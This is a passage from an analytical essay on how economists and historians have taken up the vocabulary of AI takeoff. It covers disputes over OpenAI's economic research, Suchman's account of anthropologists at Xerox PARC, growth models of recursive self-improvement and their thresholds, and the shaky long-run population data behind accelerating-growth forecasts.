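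OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring Chatterji. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should still talk about hard subjects, but that it was "an actor in the world" and people expected it to take responsibility for outcomes. His answer was a partial concession, since it gave a reason for OpenAI to treat a finding about job losses differently than a university would.

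Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* gives much the same account, but it and eWeek both rely on WIRED's reporting, so they do not confirm each other. Transformer has its own account from a former employee, who remembered policy, communications and legal staff searching drafts for unflattering implications and commenting mostly on appearances. He said that people stopped proposing projects they did not expect to be approved, which means that even a leaked list of blocked papers would understate the effect.

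The dispute is far more about conclusions than vocabulary. Economists already study job displacement in their own terms, and none of the reports suggests that OpenAI wanted its staff to write about takeoff instead. Companies also do not all push in the same direction. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has often warned that AI could automate much white-collar work, and the White House adviser David Sacks accused the company of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. An economist at Anthropic might find it easier to publish bad news about jobs than a paper arguing that such fears are exaggerated. This is a guess, but it follows the same logic as the complaint about OpenAI.

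Employment looks less coercive if the test is whether people can leave. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and kept working in the field, though he presumably could not take OpenAI's usage data with him.

### The anthropologists at Xerox

In *Consuming Anthropology*, Suchman looks back on twenty years as an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a computing research laboratory. Her account covers a longer period than anyone could yet describe at an AI company.

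In 1976 Jeff Rulifson, a computer scientist and manager, was unhappy with the models of office work that consultants were selling to Xerox. He thought they looked only at one person and one machine and missed the way people in an office work together. Inspired by reading the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, he knocked on doors at Berkeley until he found a graduate student willing to spend a summer at PARC. The next year three students spent six weeks in Xerox sales offices. The managers of those offices could refuse in principle, but they found it hard to say no because the suggestion came from their superiors. In their report, the students stressed how many decisions clerks made for themselves and how much depended on their relations with colleagues.

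By 1989 Suchman had her own research group, which came to include four anthropologists and two computer scientists. They borrowed their method from Scandinavian researchers who designed computer systems together with trade unions to promote workplace democracy. When Suchman's group presented the method to Xerox, they played down the politics and promised better products, though the managers had not asked them to. The group translated its own values into terms that a company could use, as a scholar applying for a grant might.

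In the 1990s Xerox adopted the anthropologists' language, and "knowledge" and "practice" became part of the laboratory's name. Suchman felt she had less room to disagree, even though a count of words would have suggested that anthropology had won. People had expected the anthropologists to argue when they were outsiders, but once everyone used the word "practice", interpreting it differently threatened the consensus. Staff discussed the share price at every laboratory meeting, but they treated criticism of the wider economy as naive or ungrateful to the company that employed them.

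An elite can gain control over a term by borrowing it. If AI companies start to use "diffusion" or "displacement" as economists do, the economists will have taught them something, but may find it harder to object to how the companies use the words.

Suchman thinks the critical question about such work is perhaps who sponsors the scholar. A university can also press its staff to be useful to business, but the staff can answer that a university exists for education and the public good. A company's staff have no comparable reply, because the company exists to make a profit. Her account is one person's memory of one laboratory, and Xerox was struggling at the time, which probably made its managers less patient.

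### Closed data and closed models

The AI companies look most like the elite of an enforced zone in their access to models. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department can afford. Only the companies can see inside their best models, and they also hold the records of what people use them for. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that some academics feel their work is less relevant without access to the models. A job at one of the companies doesn't guarantee access, as some employees report having little more than academics do.

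Control over data also gives a company control over definitions. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. The same month OpenAI announced, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two companies measured different things. An economist might prefer to count hours saved, or the wages a company no longer pays, but she cannot recalculate either result without the underlying records, so she has to use the companies' terms if she discusses the results at all.

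In his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" of 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, as the news agency ANI reported. How much outside scrutiny this allows depends on terms that the word "embedded" does not settle, above all whether the evaluators can choose what to examine and publish without permission. Their purpose is also narrower than an economist's, since checking whether a model is dangerous requires the model and its test results but makes little use of records of which occupations use it.

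Suchman also discusses embedding, comparing it to journalists travelling with an army. These journalists get closer to events than anyone else, and people argue about whether they can still ask hard questions. But the army does not usually employ them, and most commentators would think of a reporter on its payroll as a public relations officer. By that comparison, third-party evaluators would have more freedom than a company's own economists, provided someone other than the company pays them.

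### Ways round the companies

Outsiders can do a lot without the companies' permission. Many benchmarks are public, and anyone with enough hardware can download and test an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has released). Economists also have less need of the companies' records, because the experts whom Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Employers, workers and national statistics can supply evidence on that question. For example, an economist can ask a law firm how many people it hired without seeing an AI company's logs.

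Independent evaluators offer another route, but they can share the companies' vocabulary. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies, and it has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with EA links. An economist who asks METR for a second opinion will probably get one in the same terms the companies use.

Tenured academics can and do criticise freely. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe", and Saphra compared their suspicion to what people feel towards a religious recruiter. This scepticism seems to have done them little harm. Within universities, the pressure falls mostly on young researchers, since the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median pay of OpenAI's technical staff.

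In an enforced trading zone, the elite makes little attempt to learn what others know. The evidence that this happens in AI safety is mixed. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside universities gave for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues. One was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. The Alignment Forum admits people only once existing members trust them, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Anyone can read the forum, though, so this rule limits who can post there but not who can learn from it.

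The companies, however, have hired economists. How much this matters depends on who does the learning. In *Virtual diversity*, Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2024) argue that when scientists need knowledge from outside science, they should usually acquire interactional expertise in it themselves instead of bringing in a representative of every group. For example, a toxicologist who wants to know whether a herbicide endangers farmworkers has to understand how they spray it. They also describe an "ambassadorial model", in which one or two members of a group immerse themselves in another group's way of talking and then represent that group's thinking to their own.

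By that standard, hiring an economist is only a start. The engineers would also have to learn enough economics to understand why she objects to a measurement, and sometimes change the measurement. Rulifson met something like this standard in 1976, when he sought out anthropologists because he suspected that his own field's picture of office work was wrong. Friedlander said that OpenAI's economists help the company, as well as policymakers and the public, understand how people use AI. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the engineers read the economists' work.

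## Economists: growth models and the language of takeoff

Growth theory, the branch of economics that explains why output rises over decades, already had an equation for how research builds on earlier research. Economists could therefore discuss takeoff without inventing a new method, by asking what would have to be true for the equation to produce one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI. Tom Cunningham, the economist who led the work, left OpenAI for METR in 2025.

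### The condition for an acceleration

The equation comes from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In a common form it reads:

dA/dt = c · L^λ · A^φ

A is the level of technology. In work on AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable model with half the compute. dA/dt is how fast A improves, L is research effort, and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much discovery speeds up when research effort increases. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect the next one. It is positive if they help and negative if the easy ideas have already been found.

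If L stays fixed, growth speeds up only when φ is greater than 1. Economists have measured φ in industries from farming to semiconductors and found it well below 1, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers.

AI could change this by making research effort depend on the technology itself. Suppose that L is proportional to A, so that doubling algorithmic efficiency also doubles the research that AI systems can do. L^λ then becomes A^λ times a constant, and the equation turns into dA/dt = c′ · A^(λ+φ), where c′ is a new constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

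growth rate of A = c′ · A^(λ+φ−1)

The growth rate rises with A only when λ + φ > 1. It stays constant when the sum is 1 and falls when the sum is less than 1.

If the sum is 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. The second takes about ten and a half months, the third about nine, and the whole infinite series takes less than eight years. If the sum is 0.8, the second doubling takes nearly fourteen months and later ones take longer still, even though AI does all the extra research in both cases.

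This corrects Good, who thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Full automation of research does not guarantee one, because ideas may get harder to find faster than machines get better at finding them.

The equation also shows how loosely people use the rationalists' term "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), in a research note on the paper, lists rival meanings. Some people, including Elon Musk, apply the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, "full recursive self-improvement" refers to systems that can build their own successors. Recursive self-improvement began long ago in the first sense but has not yet happened in the last. Cunningham and his colleagues therefore kept the phrase in their title but gave it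 no technical role, and defined four narrower terms.

| Term | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | Today's output becomes an input tomorrow, as with most technologies |
| R&D automatability | AI can make improvements as good as human researchers' at the same cost, whether or not anyone uses it to do so |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI progress speeds up with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs |
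| Intelligence explosion | Capabilities become infinite in finite time |

### How strong the feedback is now

Research effort need not be proportional to A. If a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises research effort by k%, the condition becomes λk + φ > 1. When φ is below 1, this is the same as:

k × λ/(1−φ) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research, λ/(1−φ), from past growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the research staff and experimental compute used to improve it, so they put the return at about 1. At that return, the loop can sustain itself only if each doubling of efficiency leads to at least a doubling of research effort.

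They find k in two steps. They first calculate how much a model's ability improves when its algorithms become more efficient. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, and on their figures doubling efficiency adds about four and a half points. They then calculate how much research effort each point adds. For four and a half points to double research effort, each point has to add roughly 15%.

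Nobody has measured that second step properly, so they offer a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early that year it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all, and one influential trial found that it slowed them down. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency adds a little under 50% to research effort, so the acceleration would not sustain itself. At 15% a point, the engineers would have had to report roughly a tenfold gain.

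The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much a tool helps them, and coding is only part of research. But the threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list a newer estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI that efficiency rises tenfold a year when every kind of improvement is counted. If that figure replaces the threefold one and nothing else changes, the return to research roughly doubles and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing that much faster than before, each unit of it yields less than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the threshold is higher.

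The conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on which estimate of past progress is right. METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Still, the paper gives people who disagree about takeoff two numbers to debate, both of which could be measured better. METR also expects the effect of each point to grow, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

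### Bottlenecks

The number k can also fall, if AI speeds up one part of research and the rest cannot keep pace. Economists describe this with a constant-elasticity production function. For two equally important tasks it is:

Y = (½·X₁^ρ + ½·X₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

Y is output, and X₁ and X₂ are the amounts of work done on each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other.

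Suppose the tasks are writing code (X₁) and running experiments (X₂), both start at 1, and AI multiplies only X₁. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula reduces to 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂). As X₁ grows, 1/X₁ shrinks toward zero, so output approaches 2 but never exceeds it. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and output is the square of ½√X₁ + ½√X₂, which grows as long as X₁ does.

| Amount of coding | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 2 |
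|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited |

Two people could agree that AI will soon write unlimited code and still disagree about what follows, because one assumes an elasticity of substitution (σ) below 1 and the other assumes it is above 1. People who argue about takeoff rarely say which they assume.

The evidence on σ for AI research is poor. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and experimental compute to estimate how well the first can replace the second, but their results were inconclusive. The answer matters a lot because about 90% of the compute OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 seems to have gone on experiments instead of final training runs. The best test, though expensive, would be for a company to give its teams random amounts of staff and compute. As a cheap alternative,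 Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

They apply the same arithmetic to the algorithms. If training a model takes two processes that each use compute, and AI can improve only one, total compute can never drop below what the other uses. Progress then comes as a "growth spurt" that stalls. Some improvements also have their own ceiling. Software that already uses its chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

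Training compute may be another limit. Hans Gundlach and others found that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, capabilities equal T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capabilities cannot exceed 100, no matter how good the algorithms become. However, researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger runs because their companies were planning such runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, researchers might look for other kinds of algorithms.

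### From 0.7% to 30%

Economists' estimates of AI's effect on the whole economy differ enormously. The best-known sceptical case is *The simple macroeconomics of AI* by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024). He takes estimates of how many work tasks AI affects and how much it saves on each, then adds up the savings. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), AI raises total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by at most 0.71% over ten years. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the corresponding gain in GDP as 1.1% to 1.6% over the decade.

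He thinks even this may be too generous. The early evidence comes from "easy-to-learn" tasks, but many later gains would have to come from "hard-to-learn" ones, where good decisions depend on context and there is no objective measure of success for a machine to learn from.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) are at the other end with *Explosive growth from AI automation*. Both worked at Epoch AI, and Open Philanthropy supported the project. They call growth explosive if world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 30%, and they give about even odds that widespread automation followed by such growth will occur by 2100.

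The first of their three arguments adds a second loop to the research equation. Bloom and other economists estimated the return to research for the American economy at about 0.32, far below the 1 that ideas would need to sustain an acceleration by themselves. But if machines can do workers' jobs, people can use output to build more of them, and those machines produce more output. If β is the exponent on such machines in the production of goods, growth accelerates when β + 0.32 > 1, so β only has to exceed 0.68. Economists often assume that β would be 1, because a second identical factory should make as much as the first.

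The second argument requires no new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu take an estimate of how much computation a human brain does and calculate that hardware to match it would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that saved a fifth of its income could then add artificial workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. If the brain does ten times as much computation as estimated, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But hardware prices had been halving about every two and a half years, and at that pace they would fall enough to offset the difference in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

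Their third argument concerns bottlenecks, and it includes an effect that the two-task example leaves out. When machines take over some tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the tasks that are left. With σ at 0.5 and half the tasks automated without limit, output quadruples instead of doubling. If only a tenth of the tasks still need people, it rises a hundredfold. Output still has a ceiling, and growth is explosive only if the economy reaches that ceiling quickly. A hundredfold rise has to happen in less than about eighteen years to average 30% a year. They consider this their weakest argument, partly because nobody knows what share of tasks would remain.

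The gulf between 0.71% in a decade and 30% in a year comes mostly from assumptions.

| | Acemoglu | Erdil and Besiroglu |
|---|---|---|
| Which AI? | Systems much like those that existing studies measured | Systems that can flexibly replace human workers |
| When? | The next ten years | By 2100 |
| Does AI speed up research? | Not part of the calculation | Yes, in the first argument |
| Can investors multiply the workforce? | No | Yes |

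The two are therefore compatible on most points, and both could turn out right if AI stays limited for a decade and then stops being limited.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a task calculation like Acemoglu's, so the difference between their results comes from the inputs. It takes the share of exposed tasks from earlier work, as he did, but assumes that workers with AI are already 81% more productive on them, that each further year of model progress cuts the time per task by 8%, and that the cost of running the models is negligible. The resulting productivity gain is about 20% over ten years, close to thirty times his estimate. The phrase "scaling law", which comes from machine learning, accounts for none of this difference, since an economist could call the same 8% a rate of technical progress and get the same result. The important assumption is that gains from experiments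 on consulting, data analysis and management will carry over to every other exposed task.

In other cases, economists use different words for much the same distinction. Acemoglu's hard-to-learn tasks have no clear measure of success. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from "broad" ones that raise economic output, and expect the narrow ones to advance much faster because machines can easily check their own work there. Acemoglu, a sceptic about growth from AI, and Cunningham, an economist at METR, thus divide work in much the same way. They still disagree about how far progress on easily checked tasks will carry over to other work, for example whether an AI that gets very good at optimising code would go on to discover ways of learning that also work in a hospital or a law firm.

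### What economists expect

Erdil and Besiroglu write that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. Most economists seem unwilling to accept that prediction. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy), superforecasters and members of the public. In the "rapid" scenario, one of three they described for 2030, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, reduces years of research to months or days, and does this as cheaply and reliably as people do today. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

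The table gives the median forecasts for the United States in the rapid scenario. The growth figure is the yearly average for 2045 to 2049, and the others are for 2050.

| | Economists | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Adults in work or looking for it | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 6% | 8% |
| Workers' share of national income | 45% | 40% |
| Income of the median household | $100,000 | $95,000 |

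AI experts expect faster growth than the economists do but a slightly poorer typical household, which fits their lower figure for workers' share. But the two groups' growth forecasts are much closer to each other than either is to 30%. American growth averaged about 4% from 1951 to 1973. Without assuming rapid progress, the economists forecast 2.5% growth, close to the rate in recent years.

The economists attributed their caution mostly to slow adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity, and to shortages of energy and chips. The scenarios allowed for slow adoption because, according to the instructions, they described what AI could do, and regulation or social norms might delay its use.

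Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters who disagree about the economic future agree on most of the economics and disagree about AI. Karger and colleagues contradict him, finding that experts differ mainly over economic effects, but their test was imperfect. Some respondents may have taken "surpass humans at most tasks" to mean a good assistant, which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics. Of the economists, 24 worked on AI and 43 on growth and technology, so they were better informed on the subject than economists in general. Only about 3% of invited experts took part, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those who did not.

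### What economists gain and lose

The first benefit of engaging with takeoff is sharper questions. Critics can now ask anyone who predicts a fast takeoff to specify a return to research, an elasticity of substitution and a date, and can then challenge whichever is weakest.

The second is data. Cunningham and colleagues list figures that AI companies could publish without giving away much, such as how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI models. They found no public data on the last of these. Companies have begun to release related numbers, including OpenAI's hundredfold figure and Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Companies might have responded more slowly to an economist who asked for the same records to study "technical change", though nobody has tested this.

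The third is an audience. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reported the Karger survey to newsletter readers in April. The article's first sentence says economists predict large gains and large job losses "as AI takes off". But the survey's main forecast was that growth would stay close to its trend, and the dramatic figures come from a scenario that economists gave about a one-in-seven chance. Economists got readers by answering a question about takeoff, and some of those readers will have concluded that economists expect one.

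Despite these gains, the headline 15% threshold leaves out much of ordinary economics. It has no term for adoption, because AI systems can improve AI research whether or not anyone else uses them. Cunningham and his colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. That finding doesn't affect the threshold, but it is among the most useful things an economist can tell a government.

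Institutions get a little more attention, but mainly as obstacles to growth. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss regulation for several pages, and compare it with England's attempt between the 1780s and the 1840s to stop skilled workers and machinery from leaving the country. Smugglers defeated the ban, and Parliament gave it up. The comparison is useful for judging whether rules can hold growth below 30%, but less useful for judging which rules would be good.

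Growth also depends on people wanting more of what machines can make, and they may prefer a human nurse or musician. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as one of nine objections to explosive growth and suspect that those who raise it have not fully imagined an AI that could replace a person.

The most serious omission is distribution. Acemoglu predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income. He also argues that some new tasks, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online, may have negative social value, so output could rise while people became worse off. The parameters λ and φ do not capture either effect.

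The vocabulary doesn't force any of this on economists. The Karger survey started from scenarios about AI progress and still asked about wages, wealth and six policies, and the economists who took part insisted on adoption lags though nobody had required them to. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a section on how fast change could raise the cost of moving workers between jobs. But the vocabulary does draw emphasis away from these topics, because readers remember a threshold, and an economist with ten hours for AI may spend them estimating it.

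### Whose words and whose grammar?

The economics of takeoff fits fairly well with Galison's suggestion that one side of an unequal exchange may supply the words and the other the grammar. Forecasters brought the terms "recursive self-improvement" and "takeoff" to the subject. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the first term and may have originated it. The production functions, elasticities and balanced growth paths come from economics, and they determine what counts as an answer. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* combines the two in one sentence, where the outcome depends on "the drag of diminishing returns or the push of recursive self-improvement".

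Forecasters have had to learn some of the economists' language. Tom Davidson wrote a formal model of takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy in 2023, and in 2026 he published a working paper on feedback loops with three economists. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, tries to explain why Acemoglu's estimate is so low, and begins from his division of AI's effects into four channels. It argues about "extensive-margin" automation and task complementarities without first translating his argument into timelines. If rationalist vocabulary fully dominated the trading zone, Acemoglu would have been ignored until someone made that translation.

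Machine-learning researchers supply the measurements, so the contributions don't divide neatly into words from one side and grammar from the other. Cunningham's threshold is a percentage per point on an index of benchmarks, and it treats ability as a single quantity that rises with compute. Cunningham admits that the index has flaws and later splits ability in two, but his calculation uses one number. An economist who accepts the threshold also accepts a machine-learning standard of proof. Economists are also not clearly the weaker party that Galison's conjecture would make them, since they have more academic prestige than forecasters, though they depend on AI companies for data.

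The question of when growth would explode also came from outside economics, and that may matter more than where the words came from. Growth theorists had asked for decades why growth stays so steady, but most did not ask about an explosion until they encountered Good's argument. A few, such as Philippe Aghion and his co-authors in 2017, took up the question early and in their own terms.

Translating forecasts into growth theory also loses some of the forecasters' meaning. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares several growth scenarios. In the one based on Acemoglu, the world economy grows by 2.19% a year instead of 2.07%. In the one based on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, growth reaches 30% or more. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. An economist who replaces "fast takeoff" with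 a growth rate can test Aschenbrenner's claim against the national accounts each year, but if Yudkowsky is right, those accounts would look healthy until the last day.

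## Historians: long-run growth data and comparisons with past technologies

People who expect AI to make growth explode often appeal to history as well as to growth theory. They say that growth in world output has been speeding up for ten thousand years, so the steady growth of the past century is the exception and another acceleration would have precedents. This argument depends on figures for ancient output, which nobody measured at the time. Economists and forecasters took their figures from a few works on population history and fitted curves to them.

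### How a curve gives a date

Call output Y and its growth rate g, and suppose that a bigger economy grows faster:

g = a · Y^b

Here a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If b is 0, the growth rate is constant and the economy grows exponentially. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size.

For any b above 0, output becomes infinite on a definite date. The growth rate is the yearly change in Y divided by Y, so the yearly change is a · Y^(1+b). It follows that the quantity 1/Y^b falls by the same amount, a·b, every year. It reaches zero, where Y is infinite, after 1/(a·b·Y^b) years. But a·Y^b is just today's growth rate, so:

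years left = 1/(b · g)

An imaginary economy has an output of 100 and grows at 2% a year. To find b, a forecaster needs one earlier observation, for example from when output was 1.

| Growth when output was 1 | b | Years until output is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1 | 50 |
| 0.2% | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.15 | About 330 |
| 2% | 0 | Never |

In the first row, growth and output both rose a hundredfold, so b is 1. In the second, growth rose only tenfold, the square root of a hundred, so b is 0.5. The modern economy is the same in every row. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in the growth rate of the distant past moves the date by fifty years.

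### Three forecasts from the past

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained why growth might behave like this. A new idea takes the same resources to invent however many people use it, so a larger population, with more potential inventors, improves its technology faster. For most of history, technology limited how many people the land could feed, so population soon grew when technology improved. Together, these assumptions make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, the case where b is 1. Kremer fitted the model to estimates of world population from one million BC to 1990 and found that each extra billion people was associated with an annual growth rate about half a percentage point higher.

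For 1990, when the population was 5.3 billion, his figure gives 2.8% annual growth, and the formula then makes population infinite 36 years later, in 2026. Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that in 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues had also arrived at 2026, and had given the date as Friday 13 November, evidently as a joke. Kremer knew that his equation led to infinity, but expected rising incomes to prevent it because richer people have fewer children. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

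The economist Robin Hanson studied output instead of population, and he doubted that its growth followed a single accelerating curve. Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides the past into three periods of steady growth. Output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would eventually double about every six years under industry. If the next change is as large as the earlier ones, the economy after it would double every one to three weeks. The best accelerating curve Hanson tried had much larger errors and predicted infinite output in 2004.

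Roodman's curve is the one AI forecasters cite most. He developed it for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far off transformative AI was. One of its researchers defined transformative AI as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, so past growth rates were directly relevant. Roodman added random shocks to the accelerating curve to allow for events such as plagues and wars, and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BC. The median date for infinite output was 2047, plus or minus 16 years. A colleague's post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, puts the same model's forecast in less exotic terms, as a 50% chance that growth reaches 30% a year by 2043.

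The figures Roodman gives along the simple version of his curve imply that b in the formula is about 0.56. With that b and an end in 2047, the world economy should have been growing by 6.4% a year in 2019. Output had actually doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7% a year. At that rate, the formula puts the end in the late 2060s. Roodman found the same mismatch by a different method, since growth from 1990 onwards was slower and steadier than his model would predict from earlier history.

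He reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a forecast of infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model, the explosion turned into a crash.

### One atlas behind the curves

The three sets of early figures largely share an origin. Kremer's estimates going back to 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economic historian Brad DeLong turned Kremer's population figures into a series for world output, as What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains, and Hanson used DeLong's series. Roodman's series opens with $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, which is the atlas's figure of 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, the economist Angus Maddison's estimate of bare subsistence.

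When sources agree, historians ask whether their writers copied one another, and the compilers of long-run growth data mostly did. Forecasters have done some of this checking themselves. Hanson (2000) pointed out that Kremer's figures for dates before 10,000 BC came from an article that cited no sources and had not been peer reviewed, and he replaced them with newer estimates.

McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. He and Jones acknowledged that almost no data exist for Germany's population before the late Middle Ages. They also wrote that estimates for Poland before the 14th century rest on general ideas about how densely people probably lived, but they still printed numbers. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), Timothy Guinnane, an economic historian at Yale, examined how they arrived at their numbers and concluded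 that economists' results based on the atlas are unreliable.

Much of Guinnane's evidence concerns single countries. McEvedy and Jones's atlas gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population in every year before 1900, because they had no data for Afghanistan and thought the two places similar. Other economists then split the atlas's regions into modern countries and treated each as a separate observation. When Guinnane removed the African observations created this way from a well-known study of how the potato affected population, its main result was no longer statistically significant.

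Kremer and Roodman used world totals, so the invented countries matter less for their work than another of Guinnane's findings. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Two demographers whom Guinnane quotes call this a "dangerous circularity".

In Kremer's table, the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 545 million in 1600. Population therefore grew by 0.037% a year in the first period and 0.073% in the second, and this doubling is the main sign that growth sped up before modern times. It depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If the true figure was 255 million, which is 50% higher, the two rates become 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration almost disappears.

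Kremer worried that the people who made the estimates might have had a model in mind. He judged that any such model would work against his case, since drawing a smooth exponential between two dates makes growth look more constant than it was. That is a fair answer to the charge that the atlas was rigged in favour of acceleration, but it doesn't make the figure for the year 1 any more certain. He also argued that errors in ancient growth rates must be tiny in absolute terms because the rates were tiny. This holds for his main regression, which fits a straight line through all the periods. But the estimate of b depends on the ratio between early and late growth, and a tiny absolute error can change that ratio tenfold, as in the invented economy.

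Kremer's best evidence is a comparison that doesn't depend on the atlas's guesses about antiquity. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. By 1500, the four regions that still had people ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. Tasmania had no boomerangs or fire-making, and the last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out long before. Kremer puts the odds of that order arising by chance at 1 in 24. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only four regions, and they differed in more than size.

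### A trend or a revolution?

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) raised the doubts about the data on the forecasters' own forum. Garfinkel belonged to the longtermist community that had taken up these curves, and he described his research as a hobby project that got out of hand. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures from 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from one speculative paragraph in an old book. He also found little sign of a long acceleration in archaeological data, including population estimates from radiocarbon dates. When he estimated b from the population figures up to 1700, the plausible range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes zero.

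Garfinkel thinks it at least as likely that growth shifted to a faster rate once, in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. He relies on accounts by economic historians. In Robert Allen's account, as Garfinkel summarises it, expanding trade made wages in England unusually high, especially in textiles, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had cheap coal, and more of its workers could read and count. These conditions led to coal-powered machinery and organised research, which other countries copied. If Allen is right, a world economy of the same size without English wages and English coal might have industrialised much later. The size of the economy, which is all that Y measures, would not explain the timing.

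Garfinkel also cites the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas to the Old World after 1500, which many scholars think helped cause the surge in population that followed. Such an event can happen only once, and it happened in the centuries when the figures start to be usable.

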